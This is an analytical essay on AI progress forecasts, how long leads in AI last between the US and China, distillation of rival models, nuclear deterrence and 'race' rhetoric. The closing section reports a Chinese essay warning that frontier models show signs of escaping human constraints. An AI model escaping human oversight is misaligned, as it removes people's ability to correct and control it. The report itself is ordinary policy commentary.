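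Independent checks support the rate of growth more than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who counts doublings will miss that some of the past ones were easy.

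### Running out of hard tests

By early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, the hardest of which took people about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20 hours. In May METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The long tasks were also the least well measured, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

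Most benchmarks eventually become too easy in this way. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, appeared in 2020, when the best model scored 44 percent. Leading models have scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024, and none can get much higher by answering correctly, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. Scores on such a test bunch together near the top, whereas the range of possible horizons under METR's method becomes enormous. In both cases a forecaster can no longer tell whether progress has sped up or stopped.

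Harder tests are expensive. Lee calculates that paying one programmer to attempt a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find anyone willing to spend a month on it. METR nevertheless released a new set in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Progress on tasks that a computer can check was still exponential. Models also had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above" it.

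In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times those Google measured. This doesn't make METR's measurements wrong, because METR has always said that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. But Naam also finds that the gap grew between June and October, so forecasters can't correct for it by dividing by a fixed number.

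### *AI 2027* and its grades

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, made many numerical predictions that people could check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted. In July they raised this estimate to about 75 percent, based on newer data.

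The results varied widely around the average. According to their organization, the AI Futures Project, the scenario predicted that models would reach 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The result for time horizons depends on the forecast used. The project reported that progress was at 104 percent of the pace in a central run of its model, but at only 66 percent of the pace in the graph it had published, which contained an error.

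If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. So overestimating the pace by this much would change the date by only a year or two. But this assumes that the scenario gets the sequence of events right, and the 2025 results could not test that because the jump had not begun.

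The forecasters' own dates have moved in both directions. They moved later during 2025. Then *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo changed his date partly because of new data and partly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him and he now thought a one-year time horizon would be enough, where he had previously required three years. At the four-month doubling time he was using, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether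 any finite one does.

The biggest surprise came in November, when METR estimated, in the assessment that Anthropic heavily redacted, that progress at the company was about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their forecasts had put the chance of this below 4 percent. All of them now expect that a company will probably be able to replace its human researchers with AI during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this only an even chance before 2029.

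It is sensible to revise a forecast after a surprise, but the evidence for this surprise is thin. Lifland and colleagues say METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and METR writes that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations. If the true figure is near 1.3, the forecasters have probably revised their forecasts too much.

### Jensen Huang's list of failed predictions

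Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein in September that people who warn about AI have a "horrible" track record (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He had listed their mistakes earlier that month, at the conference where Trump phoned him. *黄仁勋发声* (龙玥, 2026), written for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the full list. Huang mostly didn't say whose predictions he meant, but the best-known versions are easy to find.

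Huang is right about the first forecast, that AI would replace radiologists within five years. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have passed, and AI now helps to read many scans, but hospitals still want more radiologists. In 2025 American training programs offered a record number of radiology places.

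Jensen Huang is also mostly right about forecasts of AI-written code. 新浪网's *黄仁勋：90%代码由AI生成并没有发生* (2026) quotes him in English as saying that the prediction that AI would generate 90 percent of code within 6 to 12 months "turned out to be wrong". Dario Amodei had said in March 2025 that this would happen in three to six months. He was wrong about how fast most of the world's programmers would get there, but roughly right about the companies closest to the technology. That October, he said that Claude was writing about 90 percent of the code at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with.

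Huang's third example was a prediction that half of entry-level jobs would disappear within six to nine months. He seems to have shortened the deadline. In a well-known warning from May 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. American unemployment is nowhere near that, but the five years run until 2030, so the prediction has neither failed nor come true.

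Similarly, the claim that half of all white-collar jobs would vanish within a year has not come true. But Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, gave no date when he predicted in 2025 that AI would replace half of America's white-collar workers. The "jobs apocalypse" that Huang also mentioned has no date either, so we can say only that it has not happened so far.

The remaining two items, that GPT-2 and Llama 3 were too dangerous to release, are judgments about risk. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and the caution now looks excessive. Nobody has traced a catastrophe to Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. However, a harmless release is weak evidence that a warning was mistaken, because a release with a 5 percent chance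 of causing serious harm will cause none 19 times out of 20.

The list is also one-sided, since it includes only predictions that AI would change things faster than it did. Huang left out a forecast of his own that was too slow, by his own later account. In March 2024 he guessed that AI would pass every kind of human test within five years, and said that AGI might arrive that soon if people defined it that way. Two and a half years later, on the same stage where he read out his list, he said AGI was already here.

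A list like this also can't ever include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. Huang told Klein that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of societal collapse isn't based on research. Hinton largely agrees, and has called such estimates a "wild guess", according to Scribner. But Huang's own estimate of zero isn't based on research either.

### Too slow about capability, too fast about jobs

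Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too slow. The surveys, the superforecasters and METR's original trend all underestimated the pace, sometimes by decades. The main exceptions are forecasts about robots and forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, by people who already expected very rapid progress. Even *AI 2027* did not anticipate the acceleration in November.

Forecasts have mostly predicted job losses too early. Radiologists kept their jobs even though the technology arrived, and the same may be happening to programmers. Somebody still has to check the AI's output and answer for its mistakes, and customers may ask for more work when it becomes cheaper. Forecasters tend to assume instead that an employer will replace a worker as soon as an AI can do the worker's main task. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is slower than invention.

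Revenue is an exception to the pattern, because it grew faster than even enthusiasts expected. People underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, even though they overestimated how soon it would replace workers. A company can spend heavily on AI without dismissing anybody, so "economic effect" is too broad a category.

### Why a good record says little about the endpoint

Suppose a forecaster had made no mistakes at all so far. This would still reveal very little about a ceiling. Take some measure of capability that starts at 1 and at first doubles every period, but follows an S-curve, so that growth slows as it approaches a ceiling *C*. After *t* periods its value is:

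*C* / (1 + (*C* − 1) / 2^*t*)

Here are two such curves, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000,000:

| Periods | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 999 | about 512,000 |

After five periods the curves differ by about 3 percent, although one ceiling is a thousand times higher than the other. No measurement of AI is precise enough to detect that difference, since METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. A forecaster who believed in either ceiling would have an almost perfect record. The curves differ by a factor of two only after another five periods, when the lower one has reached half its ceiling.

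The growth rate gives only slightly earlier warning of a ceiling. When an S-curve like this has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is still growing at nine-tenths of its original rate, so a doubling time of seven months would have lengthened to less than eight. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 changed by more than that when it changed its tasks. METR says it has seen no sign of a slowdown, which is evidence against a ceiling just above today's models but not against one ten times higher. It doesn't fit S-curves to its data because small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

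In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, people who expected machines to outperform all workers by 2030 made predictions for 2025 that were about as accurate as those of people who expected this later. FRI likewise found no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions in its tournament and how likely they thought human extinction was. Forecasters' short-term records therefore don't settle which of them is right about where AI leads.

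## How long a lead in AI lasts

Past progress shows how long developers have stayed ahead of one another, though it reveals little about the endpoint. The finish-line view depends on how long leads last, because a leader has to stay ahead long enough to stop everyone else from catching up.

### What a six-month lead is worth

The value of a six-month lead depends on how AI capability grows. If capability doubles every six months, the leader stays twice as capable as the follower. If it instead rises by one unit a month, the lead matters less and less. A leader with 12 units is twice as capable as a follower with 6, but by the time the leader has 60, the follower has 54.

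Faster-than-exponential growth has the opposite effect. Suppose capability after *t* months is 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is 24 for the leader and 30 for the follower. (This is Ord's growth equation with *r* = 2, so the formula has to fail at some point before month 24.)

| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/24 | 1/30 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 1/12 | 1/18 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 2 |
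| 22 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4 |
| 23 | 1 | 1/7 | 7 |

The follower is six months behind in every row. The ratio hardly changes in the first year and widens mostly in the last few months. If growth follows this pattern, a small, steady lead today is weak evidence that leads will stay small.

In all these cases the follower works alone, but real followers also copy, which can keep the lag steady even if the follower couldn't keep up by itself. Suppose the follower has fewer chips and would double its AI's capability once a year by itself, while the leader does so every six months. Without copying, the follower would fall another six months behind each year. But if copying closes a tenth of the gap (measured in doublings) each month, the lag settles at about five months, because the follower then gains as much from copying as it loses by being slower. The leader is then 1.8 times as capable as the follower.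 If the leader speeds up and doubles every three months, the lag settles at seven and a half months, and the leader is 5.7 times as capable.

### How completely R1 caught up

The usual example of fast copying is DeepSeek's R1, which came out four months after OpenAI's o1. An earlier example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and as Arbel and Tokson point out, OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. American companies also copy Chinese ones. After R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

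But R1 only partly caught up with o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds that neither R1 nor any similar model had matched o1 on them eleven months after o1 first appeared. On Epoch AI's broader index of capability, DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 scored 142.2, while the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, scored 142.7.

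A model can also do well on tests without being useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think more highly of two Chinese models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow fast.

### Distillation

A developer can also copy a rival's model more directly through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict training competing models on their models' outputs.

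Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, less than one percent. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is good material for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

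In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on a large scale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation campaigns are "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

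People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a US official who said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, also reports that analysts see distillation as only part of the explanation, and emphasizes how efficiently Chinese companies use their limited computing power.

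A few thousand worked solutions can teach a model a way of reasoning that it would not pick up from ordinary text, so the amount of text taken from American models doesn't alone show how much a developer gained from it. Even ten billion tokens from those models would be less than a tenth of one percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. In one project that Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model further.

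By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came nearly six months later and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Moonshot could have achieved this through better engineering, training on other models' answers, or both.

How long the American lead will last depends heavily on which explanation is right. If Chinese developers rely mainly on distillation, they can stay close behind but will struggle to get in front. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. American companies could then lengthen their lead by blocking the accounts. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, similarly argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S.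 accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But if Chinese developers owe their progress mainly to their own engineering, blocking accounts would do little, and they could eventually take the lead.

### Measuring the gap

News reports often give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cited a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent and called that the lowest on record, so the two were presumably measuring different things. Percentages are also hard to interpret. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scores only about 5 percent higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than eight months earlier.

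A lag in months is easier to interpret. Many estimates compare closed models, which only their developers can run, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such comparisons, and Epoch AI has also compared the two countries:

| Comparison | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
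| Open-weight models behind closed ones | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | May 2026 | 4 months |
| The same, for reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| The same, for hacking and cyber defense | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The later figures are higher, but they come from narrower tests, so they don't show that the gap has grown. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

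The measured lead can also depend on who designs the test. *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a forum thread, discusses an evaluation that the US government published in May. One participant suspected that DeepSeek's model did worse on the government's tests because DeepSeek had tuned it for public tests, but added that a less charitable reader might distrust tests that only the US government can run.

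The estimated lead also depends on how it is calculated. Scores jump when a company releases a model, so the follower's score rarely equals any score the leader has had. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that one can use the leader's next model above that score, use the next one below it, or fit a smooth line through the leader's scores. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher, was five months old, and GPT-5, which scored slightly lower, was eight months old. At the index's usual rate of 14 points a year, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind the best American model on the day Kimi came out. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the same calculation puts the gap at more than six and a half months.

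A lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's level, which is different from how far ahead the leader is now. yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that in June the best open model, GLM-5.2, had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, with both scoring 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to get there.

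### How often the leader changes

Individual companies rarely stay in front for long. In Epoch AI's scores, the lead passed between OpenAI and Google at least six times from September 2024 to April 2026. Google took it three times, and OpenAI took it back after 16, 23 and 14 days. Some of these changes may be noise, because each score's uncertainty is larger than the difference between the two companies' models. By June 2026 Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's index.

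Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, although China was never more than 14 months behind. A lead can therefore last for years without growing. American companies compete mostly with one another, so a Chinese developer can usually learn from several of them.

### Models, chips and electricity

The leads in chip lithography and stealth aircraft have lasted much longer. The Dutch company ASML is still the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Its engineers and suppliers spent many years learning to make the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and to focus it with almost perfectly smooth mirrors. The American F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, about thirty years before China's first stealth fighter.

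Secrecy only partly explains either lead. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how radar waves scatter from edges. Engineers at Lockheed later used it to design the F-117's predecessor. The Soviet Union had the theory first but lacked an aircraft industry that could apply it as quickly. Buying a lithography machine doesn't help a rival much either, because taking it apart won't show how to polish its mirrors.

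AI models are much easier to copy than this. A developer that knows a method works can try it on chips it already owns, and it can distill a rival's model through an ordinary account. Arbel and Tokson also argue that the American lead had depended largely on having more chips, but o1 drew attention to better training methods, where Chinese laboratories could make their own discoveries.

The chips themselves are like lithography, because nobody can make the best ones without ASML's machines. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays Perry World House produced with RAND, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that American companies work with ASML and with manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. In November 2026 the United States announced further restrictions on China's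 access to them.

So far the long lead in chips has produced only a short lead in models. The chip lead may still matter more than the models' scores indicate. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips is more powerful because it can run ten times as many copies. If AI takes over AI research, those copies would do the research, and the country with more chips could start to improve its models faster. Distillation doesn't remove this advantage because, as Anthropic argues in defense of export controls, a company needs advanced chips to use what it has extracted from another company's model.

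China is ahead in electricity. It added roughly 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, several times what the United States added. This was about a third of the American grid's total capacity, so Arbel and Tokson exaggerate when they write that it exceeded that total. Cheap, plentiful power lets China partly make up for less efficient chips by running more of them. Power stations are slow to build, but no country has a monopoly on the knowledge, so this lead depends mostly on how quickly each country decides to build.

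### Unreleased models

All these comparisons use only models that people outside the company can test. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, treats the measured lag between open and closed models as a minimum because the closed companies have stronger models that they have not released. For example, when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI had already announced o3, which customers could not fully use until April. Comparing R1 only with released models would have underestimated OpenAI's lead.

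But Chinese companies can hold models back too, so the real lag exceeds the public lag only by however much longer American companies wait. If American companies wait six months before releasing a model and Chinese companies wait one, a public lag of four months means a real lag of nine. If both wait six months, the real lag is also four.

Holding a model back also makes it harder to copy. Rivals can't distill a model they can't query, while its developer can use it to build the next one. If METR is right that progress inside Anthropic has doubled in speed, part of a growing lead might not show up in public scores for months. But a company that holds a model back gives up revenue it needs to pay for chips, and it still has to keep the model from being stolen. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

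### Whether a lead could overcome nuclear weapons

Even a long lead becomes dominance only if its holder can coerce or defeat its rivals, and the most important rivals have nuclear weapons. In the Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues that AGI would not change this. He says nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it. In the past, Fearon writes, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side would win. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker.

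To escape this, a country with AGI would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or build a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A surprise attack has thousands of steps, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. If the attacker has to destroy 200 weapons separately and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is only about 13 percent. If the chance for each weapon is 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying them all is about 82 percent, which still leaves almost one chance in five of losing at least one city.

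The defender can also make the task harder. Fearon suggests decoys, missiles that change course at random, and command systems disconnected from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, out of reach of the ships and submarines that hunt them. If a rival had a perfect missile shield, a country could smuggle bombs in beforehand, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be the main problem.

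The best reply is that the defender may not have time for any of this. Brundage warns that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the rules and habits that stabilized the Cold War took decades to develop. A submarine fleet takes many years to replace, and a government can't counter a weakness it hasn't noticed. The calculation above also assumes that the 200 attempts are independent, but a single flaw in the command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon expects this to be temporary unless the attacker then destroys the weapons or overthrows the government. The disarming strike that Aschenbrenner describes would require several such successes at the same time.

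Fearon is more convincing than anyone who treats a lead of a few months as certain dominance. A country with the lead would need to be very confident before it attacked, and AI can't easily give it that confidence. But his argument applies only to attacks on countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally with them, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. He also accepts that AGI could help a country win conventional battles or seize disputed territory, and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example.

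Nuclear deterrence could also survive but become more dangerous. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes workshops at which RAND's experts worried that better sensors and faster analysis would convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. Rendall and colleagues add that such fears, even if unjustified, could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

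### Signs that a lead is becoming permanent

The clearest evidence of a permanent lead would be a follower that keeps taking longer than the leader did to get from one level of capability to the next. If the leader took six months and the follower took nine, the lag would have grown by three months. A gap in scores that grows while the lag stays the same would be weaker evidence.

Epoch AI's scores showed no such change up to April 2026. The improved R1 came out about five months after o1, which had a similar score. Kimi K2.6, released eleven months after the improved R1, was also about five months behind an American model that scored slightly higher. These figures predate the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, so the next few Chinese models will be more informative. Growth in the lag would mean little unless it continued over several generations of models and appeared on tests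 that developers can't prepare for.

If Chinese developers knew that a capability existed, badly wanted it, and still could not reproduce it after two or three years, that would also be a strong sign that a lead in AI can last. This has happened with lithography but not yet with a major advance in AI models. The evidence would be stronger still if American companies had stopped releasing their best models and China remained short of advanced chips, since both would explain why Chinese developers could no longer catch up.

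Showing dominance would require different evidence, such as a navy repeatedly finding its rival's submarines in peacetime or a nuclear power shutting down its own AI program under threat. Nuclear powers might also start moving their weapons around and keeping more of them ready to fire, but they could do that merely because they feared a rival's AI.

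## Who is racing, toward what, and what the word "race" does

Governments rarely see a rival's best AI, so their fears about it depend largely on what others tell them. Americans often hear that China is racing them to build the most powerful AI. That claim may be wrong, but repeating it may help cause such a race.

### How often people call it a race

*Mainframes*, an early CSET study, searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI development as a contest between countries or companies, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" or "battle for talent". The number of articles with such language grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most of the articles that used the comparison did so to explain the state of the world. The Americans who used it to call for action came mostly from the technology industry,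 the Senate and the Defense Department.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. Competition came up 1,702 times, far more often than job losses (688), an economic gold rush (670) or killer robots (480). But more than 95 percent of the articles covered none of these themes, and even in 2020 only 1.3 percent described a competition. The search was also crude. It looked for words such as "battle" or "competition" within 20 characters of "AI", so it could have counted an article about a student AI competition. The source with the most matches was PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, so many of the matches probably concerned business rivalry rather than China.

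Both counts end before ChatGPT's release. More recently, for *International AI Narratives Research* (2024), Daniel Stone examined 300,000 words by politicians, officials, companies, campaigners and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Companies consistently talked about a race, while campaigners switched among many metaphors. Stone thinks the companies choose the word deliberately, because a race implies that the prize is worth having and that rules exist only to keep it fair. But companies might also talk about racing because they are competing. In one of Stone's examples, Dario Amodei uses the metaphor to ask for regulation, telling senators that testing should happen at regular checkpoints as companies race to be first.

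### Whether the word changes minds

Stone's best evidence that metaphors matter comes from an experiment about crime. Given the same statistics, readers tended to want more policing when crime was described as a beast and were more open to social reform when it was described as a virus. The linguist Gerard Steen and colleagues later ran a similar experiment and found no such effect.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an early experiment that gave Americans different arguments about an AI arms race with China. One group read an official's call to invest heavily and stay ahead. A second read Elon Musk's warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a third read the same warning with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to common humanity. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, cutting support for military AI spending by 27 percent. The experiment can't isolate the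 effect of the phrase "arms race", because every participant first read that one was beginning. A proper test would give two groups the same facts but describe the situation as a race to only one group.

Polls suggest that race talk has not persuaded most Americans to give up on regulation. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even when told that the United States might lose its lead. A year earlier, the same polling firm had found that most voters also wanted to keep that lead. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered being the leader in AI important. A seven-country survey experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that people generally preferred safety to innovation, although the result for China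 was not statistically significant.

Talk of a race may sway politicians more easily than voters. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes Republicans using the race to argue for less regulation and more coal, and Democrats using it to argue against selling chips to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use the story to "unlock" other policies, which need to be judged on their own merits.

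### From risky rhetoric to "dangerous fiction"

The most sustained criticism of race talk comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. Such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely, even if no race existed. But they acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

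The think tank Chatham House made the related objection in 2023 that assuming AI competition is a race leaves little room to ask whether winning would be good for everyone.

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, is blunter about the idea of a race for a decisive strategic advantage. He mainly disputes the claim that America and China are already racing for one. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that AI could plausibly reach a point at which the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. If he is right about both, such an advantage may be possible even though no race for it is under way, and persuading a second country to start racing would be a serious mistake.

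*When the Chips Are Down*, published in April 2026 by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, examines the technology companies that promoted the story of an AI race. One of the four summarizes their case in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

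This evidence shows convincingly that companies used the story to get what they wanted. It is harder to show that officials would have acted differently without the companies. Politicians had their own reasons to worry. Senator Ted Cruz warned about losing leadership to China at a 2016 hearing, and in 2017 the Chinese government announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030.

### What China is aiming for

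China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The country's most comprehensive AI strategy, AI+, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, help the economy and cope with an aging population. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves many sectors, not AGI.

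The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. But Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each of the four would spend about nine times as much a year as Alibaba. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) cites an estimate that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China.

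Low spending could mean that Chinese developers don't want to race or that they can't. Export controls and a shortage of capital would keep spending low even if they wanted to race. Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories with so few advanced chips. If the chip shortage is the main reason for their restraint, that restraint could end once China makes enough chips of its own.

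The Chinese term for AGI is also less specific than the English one. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could describe a system useful in many industries. China's latest five-year plan promises to "explore development paths" toward it. An American might read that as entering the race, though a Chinese official may mean better software for factories.

A published plan can't rule out a secret one, and the original Manhattan Project was secret. But a national project to build AGI by scaling up today's methods would need a very large share of the country's chips, and Transformer reports no concerted government move to bring them together. That is better evidence than the wording of a plan, because moving hundreds of thousands of chips would be hard to hide.

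By the same standard, the US government isn't clearly racing to AGI either. When Sriram Krishnan was a White House AI adviser, he called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction", and the AI Action Plan is mostly about infrastructure, deregulation and exports. Both governments want their countries to lead in AI, but neither has made it an official goal to reach superintelligence first.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

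Some Chinese officials now seem worried about superintelligence. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

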